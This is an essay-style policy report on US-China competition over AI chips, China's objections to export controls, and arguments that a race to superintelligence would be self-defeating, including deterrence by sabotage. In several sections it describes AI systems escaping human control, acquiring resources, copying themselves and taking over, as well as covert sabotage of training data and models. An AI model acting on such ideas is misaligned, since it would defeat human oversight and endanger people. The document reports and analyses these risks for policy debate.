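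News reports revealed that Jensen Huang had had affairs, including one with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of being a Chinese spy. He says he does not believe she is. Jensen Huang resigned on November 12, 2026. Five days later, Nvidia's chairman told investors that the board did not intend to bring him back, but on November 23 the board unanimously reinstated him, as Nolan reported in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026). Nvidia said that senior US officials had given the board input and that his return posed no national security risk. Trump, who had publicly called for Huang's return, said he had "convinced" the board.

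Huang kept the president's support but lost ground in Congress. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, opened the hearing by saying of the AI race with China, "Losing this race is not an option," according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Warren accused Huang of spending years putting national security at risk for profit. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the committee also authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

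Scott had already cleared the way for the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act to go into the defense bill. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that criticism of Huang and Nvidia pushed lawmakers to back the three measures. But the scandal did not create the measures, because Chow was already reporting on them in July, four months before Huang resigned.

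An affair has no bearing on whether selling chips keeps Chinese developers dependent, and MacCarthy makes the same point about Huang's resignation. The revelations about smuggling matter more, because they are a good reason to give less weight to Nvidia's assurances about where its chips go. Huang had long insisted that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China (CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*, 2026), but at the Senate hearing he said he now believed that people were smuggling computers containing them (PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026).

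The Megaspeed case raises doubts about licensed sales, because the H200 rule relies on sellers to check their customers. Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a newly created Singapore company bought it from a company owned by Alice Huang. The United States had tightened its rules on sales to Chinese-owned companies three weeks earlier. Megaspeed had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but McGuire says Megaspeed kept getting chips from other Nvidia customers. A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed helped divert technology to China, and the company has denied wrongdoing.

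Smuggling is also a problem for supporters of a ban, since it shows that Chinese buyers can get around one. How much smuggling helps either side's case depends on how many chips reached China. Senators repeatedly asked Huang how many had gone to Megaspeed, and he did not give a figure.

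## The Chinese government's case

Supporters and opponents of chip sales both want to keep the United States ahead of China, and the Chinese government objects to that aim. It sees export controls as an effort to contain China, with security as the excuse. It argues that relying on American chips would let Washington put pressure on China at any time, so China has to make its own. Chinese leaders also say AI must stay under human control, but they oppose letting the country that withholds the chips write the safety rules, because those rules could keep China in second place for good.

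### Export controls as containment

The US Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips on November 16, 2026. The next day Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction." Long-arm jurisdiction is Beijing's term for applying American law to business between other countries, such as a Malaysian data center renting chips to a Chinese company. Guo also accused the United States of overstretching the idea of national security to suppress China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Chinese Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from an understanding between the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

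There is some support for this reading. The rule applies to any company headquartered in China, so it covers online shops as well as weapons makers. Americans have also said openly that they want to hold China back. Anthropic hopes to lock in a long American lead, and Lutnick wanted H20 sales to keep Chinese developers dependent. Asia Times (2026) quotes a July commentary from Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, which argues that Washington no longer expects to eliminate China as a competitor and is trying to keep its advantage for as long as possible. Amodei describes the buffer he wants in similar terms, though with a different motive.

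American officials have a good reason for making the rule broad. The same chip can train a shopping assistant or a targeting system, and a rule limited to military buyers would be easy to evade because civilian companies could pass their chips on. China's policy of military-civil fusion also encourages those companies to share technology with the army. So a government that feared only the Chinese army might write much the same rule as one that wanted to contain China. The H200 decision is harder to explain as containment, because a government trying to hold back all of Chinese AI would be unlikely to approve a chip so much more powerful than the H20.

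### Self-reliance as defense

Chinese leaders saw the danger of depending on American technology before AI chips became the main dispute. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from selling to ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, for breaking a settlement over its sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE could not build its products without American parts, so it halted its main operations within a month. Trump lifted the ban that summer in return for a $1 billion fine. Two years later Washington used the foreign direct product rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei.

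The Chinese government now treats self-reliance in chips as a matter of security. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that China should build AI hardware and software under its own control. Later that year Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about suspected back doors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied there were any. In a September 2026 essay, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed stronger domestic technology among the answers to the risks of AI, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* by the American think tank SCSP (2026).

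Self-reliance slows Chinese developers in the short run, and officials disagree about how much delay to accept. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* collects specialists' views after the two presidents met in May 2026. Lizzi Lee, one of the specialists, says Beijing dragged out purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips while officials argued over whether they would deepen China's dependence. China's top AI companies wanted the chips, especially for work that domestic chips could not yet do, but security officials would accept them only as a stopgap. Aidan Powers-Riggs of the Center for Strategic and International Studies adds that Nvidia's chips come through Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. Buying them would leave Chinese AI relying on Taiwan as well as the United States.

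China, too, has used other countries' dependence against them. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which are used in magnets for cars and missiles. In 2025 it restricted rare earth exports in response to American measures, then suspended some of the restrictions under a truce.

In Jervis's terms, China's production of its own chips looks defensive because it threatens nobody directly. But the Chinese army can also use Huawei's chips, and the United States loses a means of pressure once China no longer needs Nvidia. American officials cannot tell from the chip factories alone whether China wants to protect itself from coercion or to coerce other countries.

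### Safety rules and second place

China's proposals for governing AI pair safety with wider access to the technology. On July 26, 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its plan for "global dominance," Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization at the World AI Conference in Shanghai (China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025)). The government issued its nonbinding Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. Its safety section calls for timely risk assessment, a system for testing AI, and sharing information about threats. Other sections call for more computing infrastructure, open-source models, and help for developing countries. In his speech, Li named the shortage of AI chips as an obstacle to progress.

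Xi opened the next year's conference in person. The day before, on July 16, 2026, China and 28 other countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed an agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). In his speech, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and a weather-warning system for 30 countries (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). He said China would also develop AI centers with six international groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. He urged countries to "forestall loss of control" of AI, but also to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others.

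The American rules may make this offer more attractive. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), Indonesia was a founding member of WAICO and Thailand's prime minister spoke at the opening ceremony. Four months later, the United States began requiring licenses to ship advanced chips to either country. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes WAICO as a way to compete with the United States over AI governance and draw developing countries toward Chinese technology. She also notes that China's earlier attempts to set up such bodies have not been very successful.

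The fear of being kept in second place is clearest in Chinese commentary. Chen Xia, a columnist quoted by Asia Times, accuses Washington of seeking global AI rules that would put other countries at a permanent disadvantage. Chen expects Washington to concede nothing on China's main priorities, which are access to technology and looser export controls.

A safety rule could lengthen the American lead. Suppose American models are six months ahead, and both countries agree to develop AI at half speed. China would then need 12 months to reach the level of today's American models, so the lead in months would double. The United States would also keep its larger stock of chips. A fixed limit on model capabilities would shrink the lead, because American developers would have to stop there while Chinese developers caught up. Amodei's plan combines limits on speed with chip controls, and China has good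 reason to refuse that combination.

Xi asked for both safety and access again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. At a meeting with Trump, he called on the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control," according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The same day, in *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), he urged Asia-Pacific leaders to create a "nondiscriminatory environment" for cooperation on technology. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*, 2026), though he also proposed working together on "super intelligence."

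### How each side misreads the other

The Commerce Department sees the American rule on remote access as closing a gap in the existing controls. To the Chinese government it looks like an escalation, because the United States extended its controls to more of China's trading partners three days before the two presidents met. The two governments also see China's practice of releasing open models differently.

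Chinese companies release many of their best models openly, which Xi presents as sharing. But in a joint report on November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee called the practice "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence," backed by state policy and capital. In the foreword, the chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and it worked, and removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars. Beijing and Washington remember ZTE for opposite reasons, but both concluded that relying on the other's technology is dangerous.

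Both readings are partly right. Schaefer also thinks open models give China a rare opportunity to make other countries dependent on its technology, and the Trump administration promotes American open models for a similar reason. But each side overlooks the other's need. A Chinese company that is short of chips will struggle to serve millions of users from its own data centers. If it gives the model away, users can run it on their own chips. American controls may therefore have encouraged Chinese companies to release open models, which Congress now sees as a threat. If Congress responds with tighter controls, those companies will have more reason to release them, much as Jervis's spiral model predicts. The deterrence model also fits, because a government that wanted other countries to depend on it would promote open models too.

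### Is the concern for safety sincere?

Some Americans suspect that Chinese leaders talk about safety to slow the United States down, and Trump has said that attempts to constrain AI would only benefit China. Yet when Amodei called for an American slowdown in September, China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering," according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). This is imperfect evidence against that suspicion, since Amodei also wanted to keep chips from China. But before Xi's visit to Washington that month, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, which is hard to reconcile with a Chinese campaign for delay.

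Chinese officials have also warned at home that AI could escape human control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the warnings back to a safety framework issued in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The framework did not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A year later the regulator added the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence. In May 2026 it and other agencies issued guidelines that require developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behavior. These rules for Chinese developers suggest that the warnings are not aimed only at Washington.

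Fear of American AI gives Beijing another motive. According to Lee, Chinese officials first thought Anthropic's Mythos was hype or a pretext to restrict Chinese access. They then began to worry that American companies could build powerful tools for cyberattacks and deny them to China while Chinese networks remained exposed. This is a believable reason to want rules on cyberattacks, but it concerns AI under American control more than AI that no one controls.

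SCSP asks whose control Xi means by "human control." Chen Yixin began his essay with political security, warning that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could set off unrest, and called for stronger Party leadership. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and even official translations differ. One English version of the Shenzhen report has Xi warning about AI's "security risks," while the version Xinhua supplied to the government's website has "safety risks." Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI was in the July speech, but she still finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment the way safety researchers abroad do.

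The two meanings of control can be compatible, because a party determined to stay in power has reason to fear an AI that nobody can control. In practice, though, they compete for developers' attention. A Chinese developer is more likely to get into trouble over a politically sensitive answer than over a distant catastrophe, so it has more reason to test for politically sensitive answers.

A report from the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led international organization, is evidence that Chinese and Western experts are at least starting to describe AI's dangers in similar terms. In March 2026, more than 50 experts from around the world discussed a plan for the report at a meeting chaired by Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (World Internet Conference (2026)). The conference's AI committee, which is affiliated with China's Cyberspace Administration, released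 the report that autumn. MacCarthy writes that it uses Western-style vocabulary and threat assessments. Foreign experts may account for some of the similarity. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge co-led the program behind the committee's 2025 report, according to China Daily (2025). The new report does not bind Chinese developers, but common terms would make it easier for experts in both countries to compare their tests.

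The American doubts are best supported on publication. By Anthropic's count, few top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations by 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies that have published a frontier safety policy, which sets out the dangers a developer will test for and how it will respond. None is Chinese, although Zhipu, a Beijing developer, promised in 2024 to publish one.

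Chinese developers may do more safety work than they publish. SCSP cites a report that DeepSeek tests its models for frontier risks without releasing the results, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has drawn up a framework with "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous capabilities. American policies have gaps too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits five American developers with fuller frameworks but finds that some lack numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. The five developers published their updated frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, so law probably explains part of the difference between the two countries.

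China could pass such a law without Washington's consent. Its standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, and Beijing could require the assessments and make the results public. A Chinese developer might object that Congress would use any weakness the developer disclosed as grounds for a ban. But fear of being kept in second place is a much weaker reason to keep test results secret than to refuse a joint limit on the pace of AI development. Outsiders can test open models themselves, though usually only after release, when the developer can no longer recall them.

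## The case that racing defeats its own purpose

Some researchers argue that a race to superintelligence would be a mistake even for the country that won. They start from the racers' own belief that superintelligence could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, and ask how a nuclear-armed rival would respond to a country about to gain one. They do not assume that AI is harmless or that China is friendly.

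### Jervis's two conditions, applied to AI

Suppose an American company builds a very large data center, with government help, because Washington fears Chinese AI. Officials in Beijing can see the building, but not whether the company will use it to train a coding assistant, a model that finds flaws in Chinese power grids, or one model that does both. They prepare for the worst and pay for a larger cluster, which American officials take as proof that they were right to worry. How dangerous this becomes depends on Jervis's two conditions, which are whether attack has the advantage and whether others can tell defense from attack.

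*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI often favors the attacker. An engineered virus spreads while doctors are still looking for a treatment. Power grids and water plants may run software with known flaws for years, because the equipment can't stop for repairs or the software's maker has gone out of business. A defender has to find every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. These examples concern terrorism and are weaker evidence about war between states, because a government that blacked out American cities would have to expect retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues also accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is harder to attack. The Firefox developers' work with Mythos shows that defenders can use the same AI to find and fix flaws first.

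The most serious possibility is that AI would weaken nuclear deterrence. The United States and China deter each other because each could retaliate after a first strike. AI might help one of them find the other's submarines and mobile launchers, or run a missile defense that stopped whatever survived. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that any AI could do this reliably. An attacker would have to destroy nearly every weapon at once with a plan nobody could test in real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or find other ways to deliver a bomb.

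Sudden progress could also make it advantageous to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does AI research 100 times as fast as a human. Like Aschenbrenner, they think such a workforce could fit a decade of AI development into a year. A government slightly behind such a project might think it had only weeks to act.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether a small lead would be enough for one country to dominate another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum number the levels of AI capability and suggest that a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A 15-level lead is also hard to gain, because rivals can steal a model, distill it, or sabotage its developer.

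AI looks worse on Jervis's other condition. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that the civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical. AI is also used in so much of the economy that inspectors looking for military uses would learn a country's commercial and military secrets.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI capabilities are also hard to measure. A satellite can photograph missiles, but tests of what an AI model can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could each conclude that they were stronger and enter a confrontation that one would have avoided with better information. One might not even know that the other's hackers were already inside its networks.

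*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It reports that scholars tend to avoid calling the whole AI competition an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a particular weapon. That difference also makes AI harder to give up, since a government can abandon a class of missile without losing anything its hospitals and banks need, but can't do the same with AI.

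Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that general limits on military AI would probably fail for this reason, but they make an exception for superintelligence. They expect that a superintelligence project would stand out because it would need the very largest data centers. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips. American companies also use their largest clusters for commercial products, which already makes such a project harder to identify. Even an inspector who correctly identified one couldn't tell whether its owner wanted protection or dominance, because the same system would provide both. An agreement that nobody builds superintelligence would avoid that problem, since the owner's intentions would no longer matter.

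In Jervis's scheme, when defense has the advantage, states that cannot tell defense from attack still alarm one another, but each can usually make itself secure without leaving the other helpless. When attack has the advantage, they can't both be secure. Defensive uses of AI are clearly hard to tell from offensive ones. How dangerous that is depends on whether superintelligence would favor the attacker as heavily as advocates of racing believe.

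### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program to race to AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman published their paper the next month. For the sake of argument, they grant the two assumptions they think such a race needs. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The other is that governments are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care most about their own survival.

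A Chinese government that fitted this description would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence. It might attack the data centers or chip factories before the project was finished, using hackers or conventional missiles, and hope that the war stayed limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid that risk:

- China might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have nobody to race.
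- The United States might hide the project, but its construction, power use, chip purchases and staff would probably reveal it.
- China might hold back because it expected to win, but only in a race so close that neither country had time to spare for safety.

Better security would not solve the problem. Chinese spies can erase the American lead if they are able to steal the research, but stopping them would give China a stronger reason to attack. This also counts against seeking a wide lead for the sake of safety. By Katzke and Futerman's logic, the 12-24 month lead that Anthropic hopes for would give China more reason to attack than a lead of several months, at least once Beijing believed that superintelligence was near.

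Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a race would lead to an attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, though this would also give them less reason to make their own AI safe. They would also hesitate to bomb a nuclear power for running computers. But in the Cuban missile crisis the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war to keep the Soviet Union from gaining an advantage, and leaders might do so again if they could see a rival's AI improving itself rapidly. Competition over AI could also make a crisis over Taiwan, where TSMC is based, more likely to end in war.

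Katzke and Futerman next consider loss of control. They don't estimate its probability, but they argue that anyone who believes AI could give one country a decisive advantage should think loss of control both more likely and more harmful. An AI system that could defeat the armies of great powers would be just as dangerous to its own developer if it escaped control. It would also have to improve very quickly to give one country such an advantage, because slow improvement would let rivals catch up or intervene. Quick improvement leaves little time to check whether the methods that controlled one version still work on the next.

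Even if the United States avoided both war and loss of control, a few people at a company or in the security services would command a system stronger than any army. They would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, which would make a coup much easier. Supporters of racing want to protect liberal democracy from a Chinese superintelligence, but Katzke and Futerman think an American one could also end it, especially if its builders had worked in secret and in a hurry, with little oversight from Congress or the public.

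Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of a race: losing it, starting a war, and losing control of AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races. Losing is a danger because at most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. Two of the three authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the two papers do not independently support each other.

The argument applies only to people who accept its assumptions. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan did not expect AGI soon and wanted the United States to win a long contest for customers, and the argument doesn't show that this goal is irrational. Nor is it an argument against every chip control. Katzke and Futerman say that a country can try to keep a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. But their argument does apply to Aschenbrenner, and to Amodei when he proposed using AI to achieve "robust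 military superiority."

### When restraint is rational

A government might accept all of this and still race, for fear that its rival will. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own, whether or not China keeps control. The United States therefore builds one, because 10% is less than 20%. But an agreement that convinced it that the chance of China building one was below 10% would reverse the decision without changing what it wanted.

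Whether such an agreement could last depends on what each country gains by breaking it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. In a trust dilemma, each prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of superintelligence create a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma and revise two of its payoffs. They lower the payoff when both countries race, because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage.

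| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision | Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The payoffs are illustrative, and their order matters more than their size, but they can be used to calculate how much trust restraint requires. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. In the trust dilemma, a country can expect 10*p* if it holds back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, if it races. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the value of *p*.

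The revised payoffs help less than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest. They say these payoffs mean racing is no longer the dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the rival does. But if *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back yields an expected payoff of 3*p*, while racing yields 3*p* + (1 − *p*). Racing is therefore better unless the rival is certain to hold back, in which case the two are equal.

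Their better argument is that each country's choice affects the other's. Suppose China would be 70% likely to hold back if the United States did, but only 40% likely if the United States raced. Holding back would then be worth 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 to the United States, and racing would be worth 3 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.6 = 1.8. They also expect cooperation to bring further benefits, such as joint safety research, which would make mutual restraint worth more than it is in the table.

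If one country's racing prompts its rival to race, a false belief that a race is under way can start one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were releasing many of their models openly. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless.

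### What a race does to the value of testing

Racing could make risk assessment less useful as well as rarer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a framework from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its models are no more capable than it knows how to handle. Tests show whether a new model is about to exceed that limit, in which case the developer has to stop. If the developer can't stop because a rival would overtake it, the test has little practical value. A government that wants to save time in a race would then find testing easy to cut.

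A race would also give researchers less time to study each model and to use it in safety research. If it doubled the speed of development, a stronger model would replace each one in half the time. Competition would meanwhile draw people and chips into making models more capable.

People who favor speed reply that safety researchers need powerful models to study, a point Amodei has also made, and can use them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept part of this but point out that better alignment would remove only one of the five catastrophes they worry about, a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals. Someone could still use an obedient AI to seize power, or a rival could start a war to prevent that. Rapid change could overwhelm institutions one after another, or people could gradually hand over so many decisions that they no longer governed themselves. Preventing these requires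 laws, treaties and public debate, which better AI models do not speed up much.

These arguments are based on incentives, not on measurements of how much testing any developer has given up. They explain how a race could be dangerous even if most developers were careful. Rendall and colleagues warn that the least cautious developer might decide the outcome for everyone, because one uncontrolled superintelligence would be enough.

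They also propose that rival countries share what they learn about alignment, which needs no treaty. Each has a reason to share because no country benefits when its rival loses control of an AI system. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Some AI safety research may be harder to share, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful to an army.

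### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang see the same danger but propose a different response. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton put the acceptable chance of setting fire to the atmosphere at three in a million. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a more than 10% chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind.

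Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt would work, since armies want many of the abilities that would trigger it. They also oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI, because China would try to stop it, possibly by attacking. Katzke and Futerman treat the risk of attack as a reason for both countries to agree to hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues would instead use the threat of attack to restrain them. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed itself.

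A government worried about a rival's project would start by spying on it. Next, hackers or bribed employees could quietly spoil the training data or the model. If that failed, the government could openly attack the data center's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the building. Hendrycks and colleagues think a developer could not prevent all of this. An underground data center might take three to five times as long to build and bring the cost of the project to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get at it.

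For the threat to deter anyone, governments must be able to see dangerous projects and distinguish them from data centers that only run chatbots. They must believe that their rivals are able and willing to attack, and they must know what would provoke an attack and how far it might go, so that they don't mistake a cyberattack on one project for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend inspections, clear communication about each stage of escalation, and building data centers far from cities.

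Critics have found weaknesses in each of these conditions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers make progress without huge data centers, which would leave less to detect or attack. Sabotage could then delay superintelligence but not permanently prevent it. A government might also bomb a site because it wrongly believed that a rival was training a secret model there.

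The threat may not be credible either. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear power's apparently harmless data center. They cite Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, an American research organization, and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). Cyberattacks would be less dangerous but might not do enough damage. AI may also make software much easier to defend, which would leave only missiles, and threats to use those against a nuclear power are the hardest to believe.

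Covert sabotage is easier to carry out but harder to use as a deterrent. Karl Mueller, also of RAND, notes that threatening retaliation is a poor way for a country to protect its AI projects when nobody knows who the attacker was. That supports the claim that sabotage is hard to stop. But training runs also fail by accident, so a developer might blame a rival for an ordinary fault or fail to recognize sabotage meant as a warning. A model that foreign hackers have secretly altered would also be harder to test for safety.

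Agreed red lines may be the hardest condition to meet. MAIM works only if leaders on both sides already believe in it, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that someone able to act will not have heard of it. The red lines would also have to change as methods improved. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, examines what would have to change for the proposal to meet the conditions for deterrence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite that essay and a commentary by Mueller and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr, among the reasons to think MAIM might be unstable.

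Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that MAIM already described relations between the AI powers. Since then, American companies have begun using AI to speed up AI research, and no rival has visibly stopped them. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because successful sabotage might stay secret and the proposal mainly targets fully autonomous AI research. But it shows how hard it is to draw the line when AI takes over the work gradually.

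Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think sabotage deserves study as a way to buy time if a catastrophe seems close. They can't say whether it would make nuclear war more or less likely than a race would. Hendrycks and colleagues also regard the standoff as temporary and expect the fear of sabotage to persuade governments to accept inspections.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and learn to counter an adversary's AI weapons, so that it can avoid disaster however AI develops. It recommends neither racing nor trying to slow anyone down. If the strategy worked, defense would become stronger relative to offense, and coming second would be less frightening. It would offer less protection against an AI system that escaped from an American developer.

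### Objections to the argument

Political scientist Sarah Kreps argues, in the opening paper of her collection with colleagues, that uncertainty, rather than speed, causes crises. She thinks the long period before AGI is the most dangerous, because nobody knows what anyone else has. From 1945 to 1962, uncertainty about each other's power and intentions helped bring the United States and the Soviet Union into repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that faster and more open development would shorten the equivalent period for AI, and that AGI itself might then help leaders predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

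This argument depends on openness at least as much as on speed. Kreps assumes that governments can see test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, but she admits that a country that reveals this information may lose out to one that hides it. A race gives both countries more reason to hide it. She also assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away and treats it mainly as a tool for prediction. She discusses false outputs and leaders who trust them too much, but not AI systems that resist correction. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, makes nearly the opposite case in the same collection. He expects computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, and he thinks the pace itself will make crises likely.

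Fearon's objection is more fundamental. He denies that AI would give anyone a decisive advantage over a well-prepared nuclear power. If he is right, China has much less reason to attack an American project, and Katzke and Futerman's route to war mostly disappears. The main reason to race mostly disappears too, so racing would still be a mistake, though one less likely to start a war. Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might still strike.

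Fearon worries less about superintelligence than about AI helping small groups build biological or chemical weapons and spread propaganda that turns societies against themselves. He asks how anyone can usefully define superintelligence when people cannot yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be real even if it is hard to imagine, as viruses were before modern medicine. That is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses the danger, but it does not show how likely the danger is.

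Another objection is that not every government puts survival first. Katzke and Futerman assume that every government does, and they say that they do not argue for this assumption. A government that wanted to dominate others might prefer winning alone to mutual restraint. It would then face a prisoner's dilemma even if its rival did not, and it would use the rival's restraint to get ahead. Jervis's deterrence model assumes an adversary of this kind.

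However, ambition alone does not make racing rational. An ambitious government also loses if it provokes a nuclear war or builds an AI system that it cannot control. Racing makes sense only if the government believes these dangers are small or wants victory enough to accept them. In Katzke and Futerman's table, a government sure that its rival would hold back would choose to race only if the value of racing alone rose from 2 to more than 10.

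Chinese officials can raise the same objection about the United States, whose AI Action Plan refers to "global dominance." Rendall and colleagues count the H200 decision as a sign that Washington has not been racing consistently. But if either government wants dominance, one-sided restraint by the other is a poor response. Inspections that expose cheating and a believable threat to disable that government's AI project would be more useful.

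## Is China racing to superintelligence?

Much of the American debate assumes that China is trying to build superintelligence first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has worked with Chinese experts on AI safety, disagrees. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), which Rendall and colleagues quote, he describes the story as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a passage with the basic logic, which is that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win."

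China competes with the United States in AI, and in 2017 its government set the goal of leading the world in the field by 2030. Ó hÉigeartaigh denies only that Beijing is trying to reach AGI or superintelligence first in order to dominate other countries. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that the real race to AGI is between American companies. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) disagrees and sees two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers.

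### Plans, chips and money

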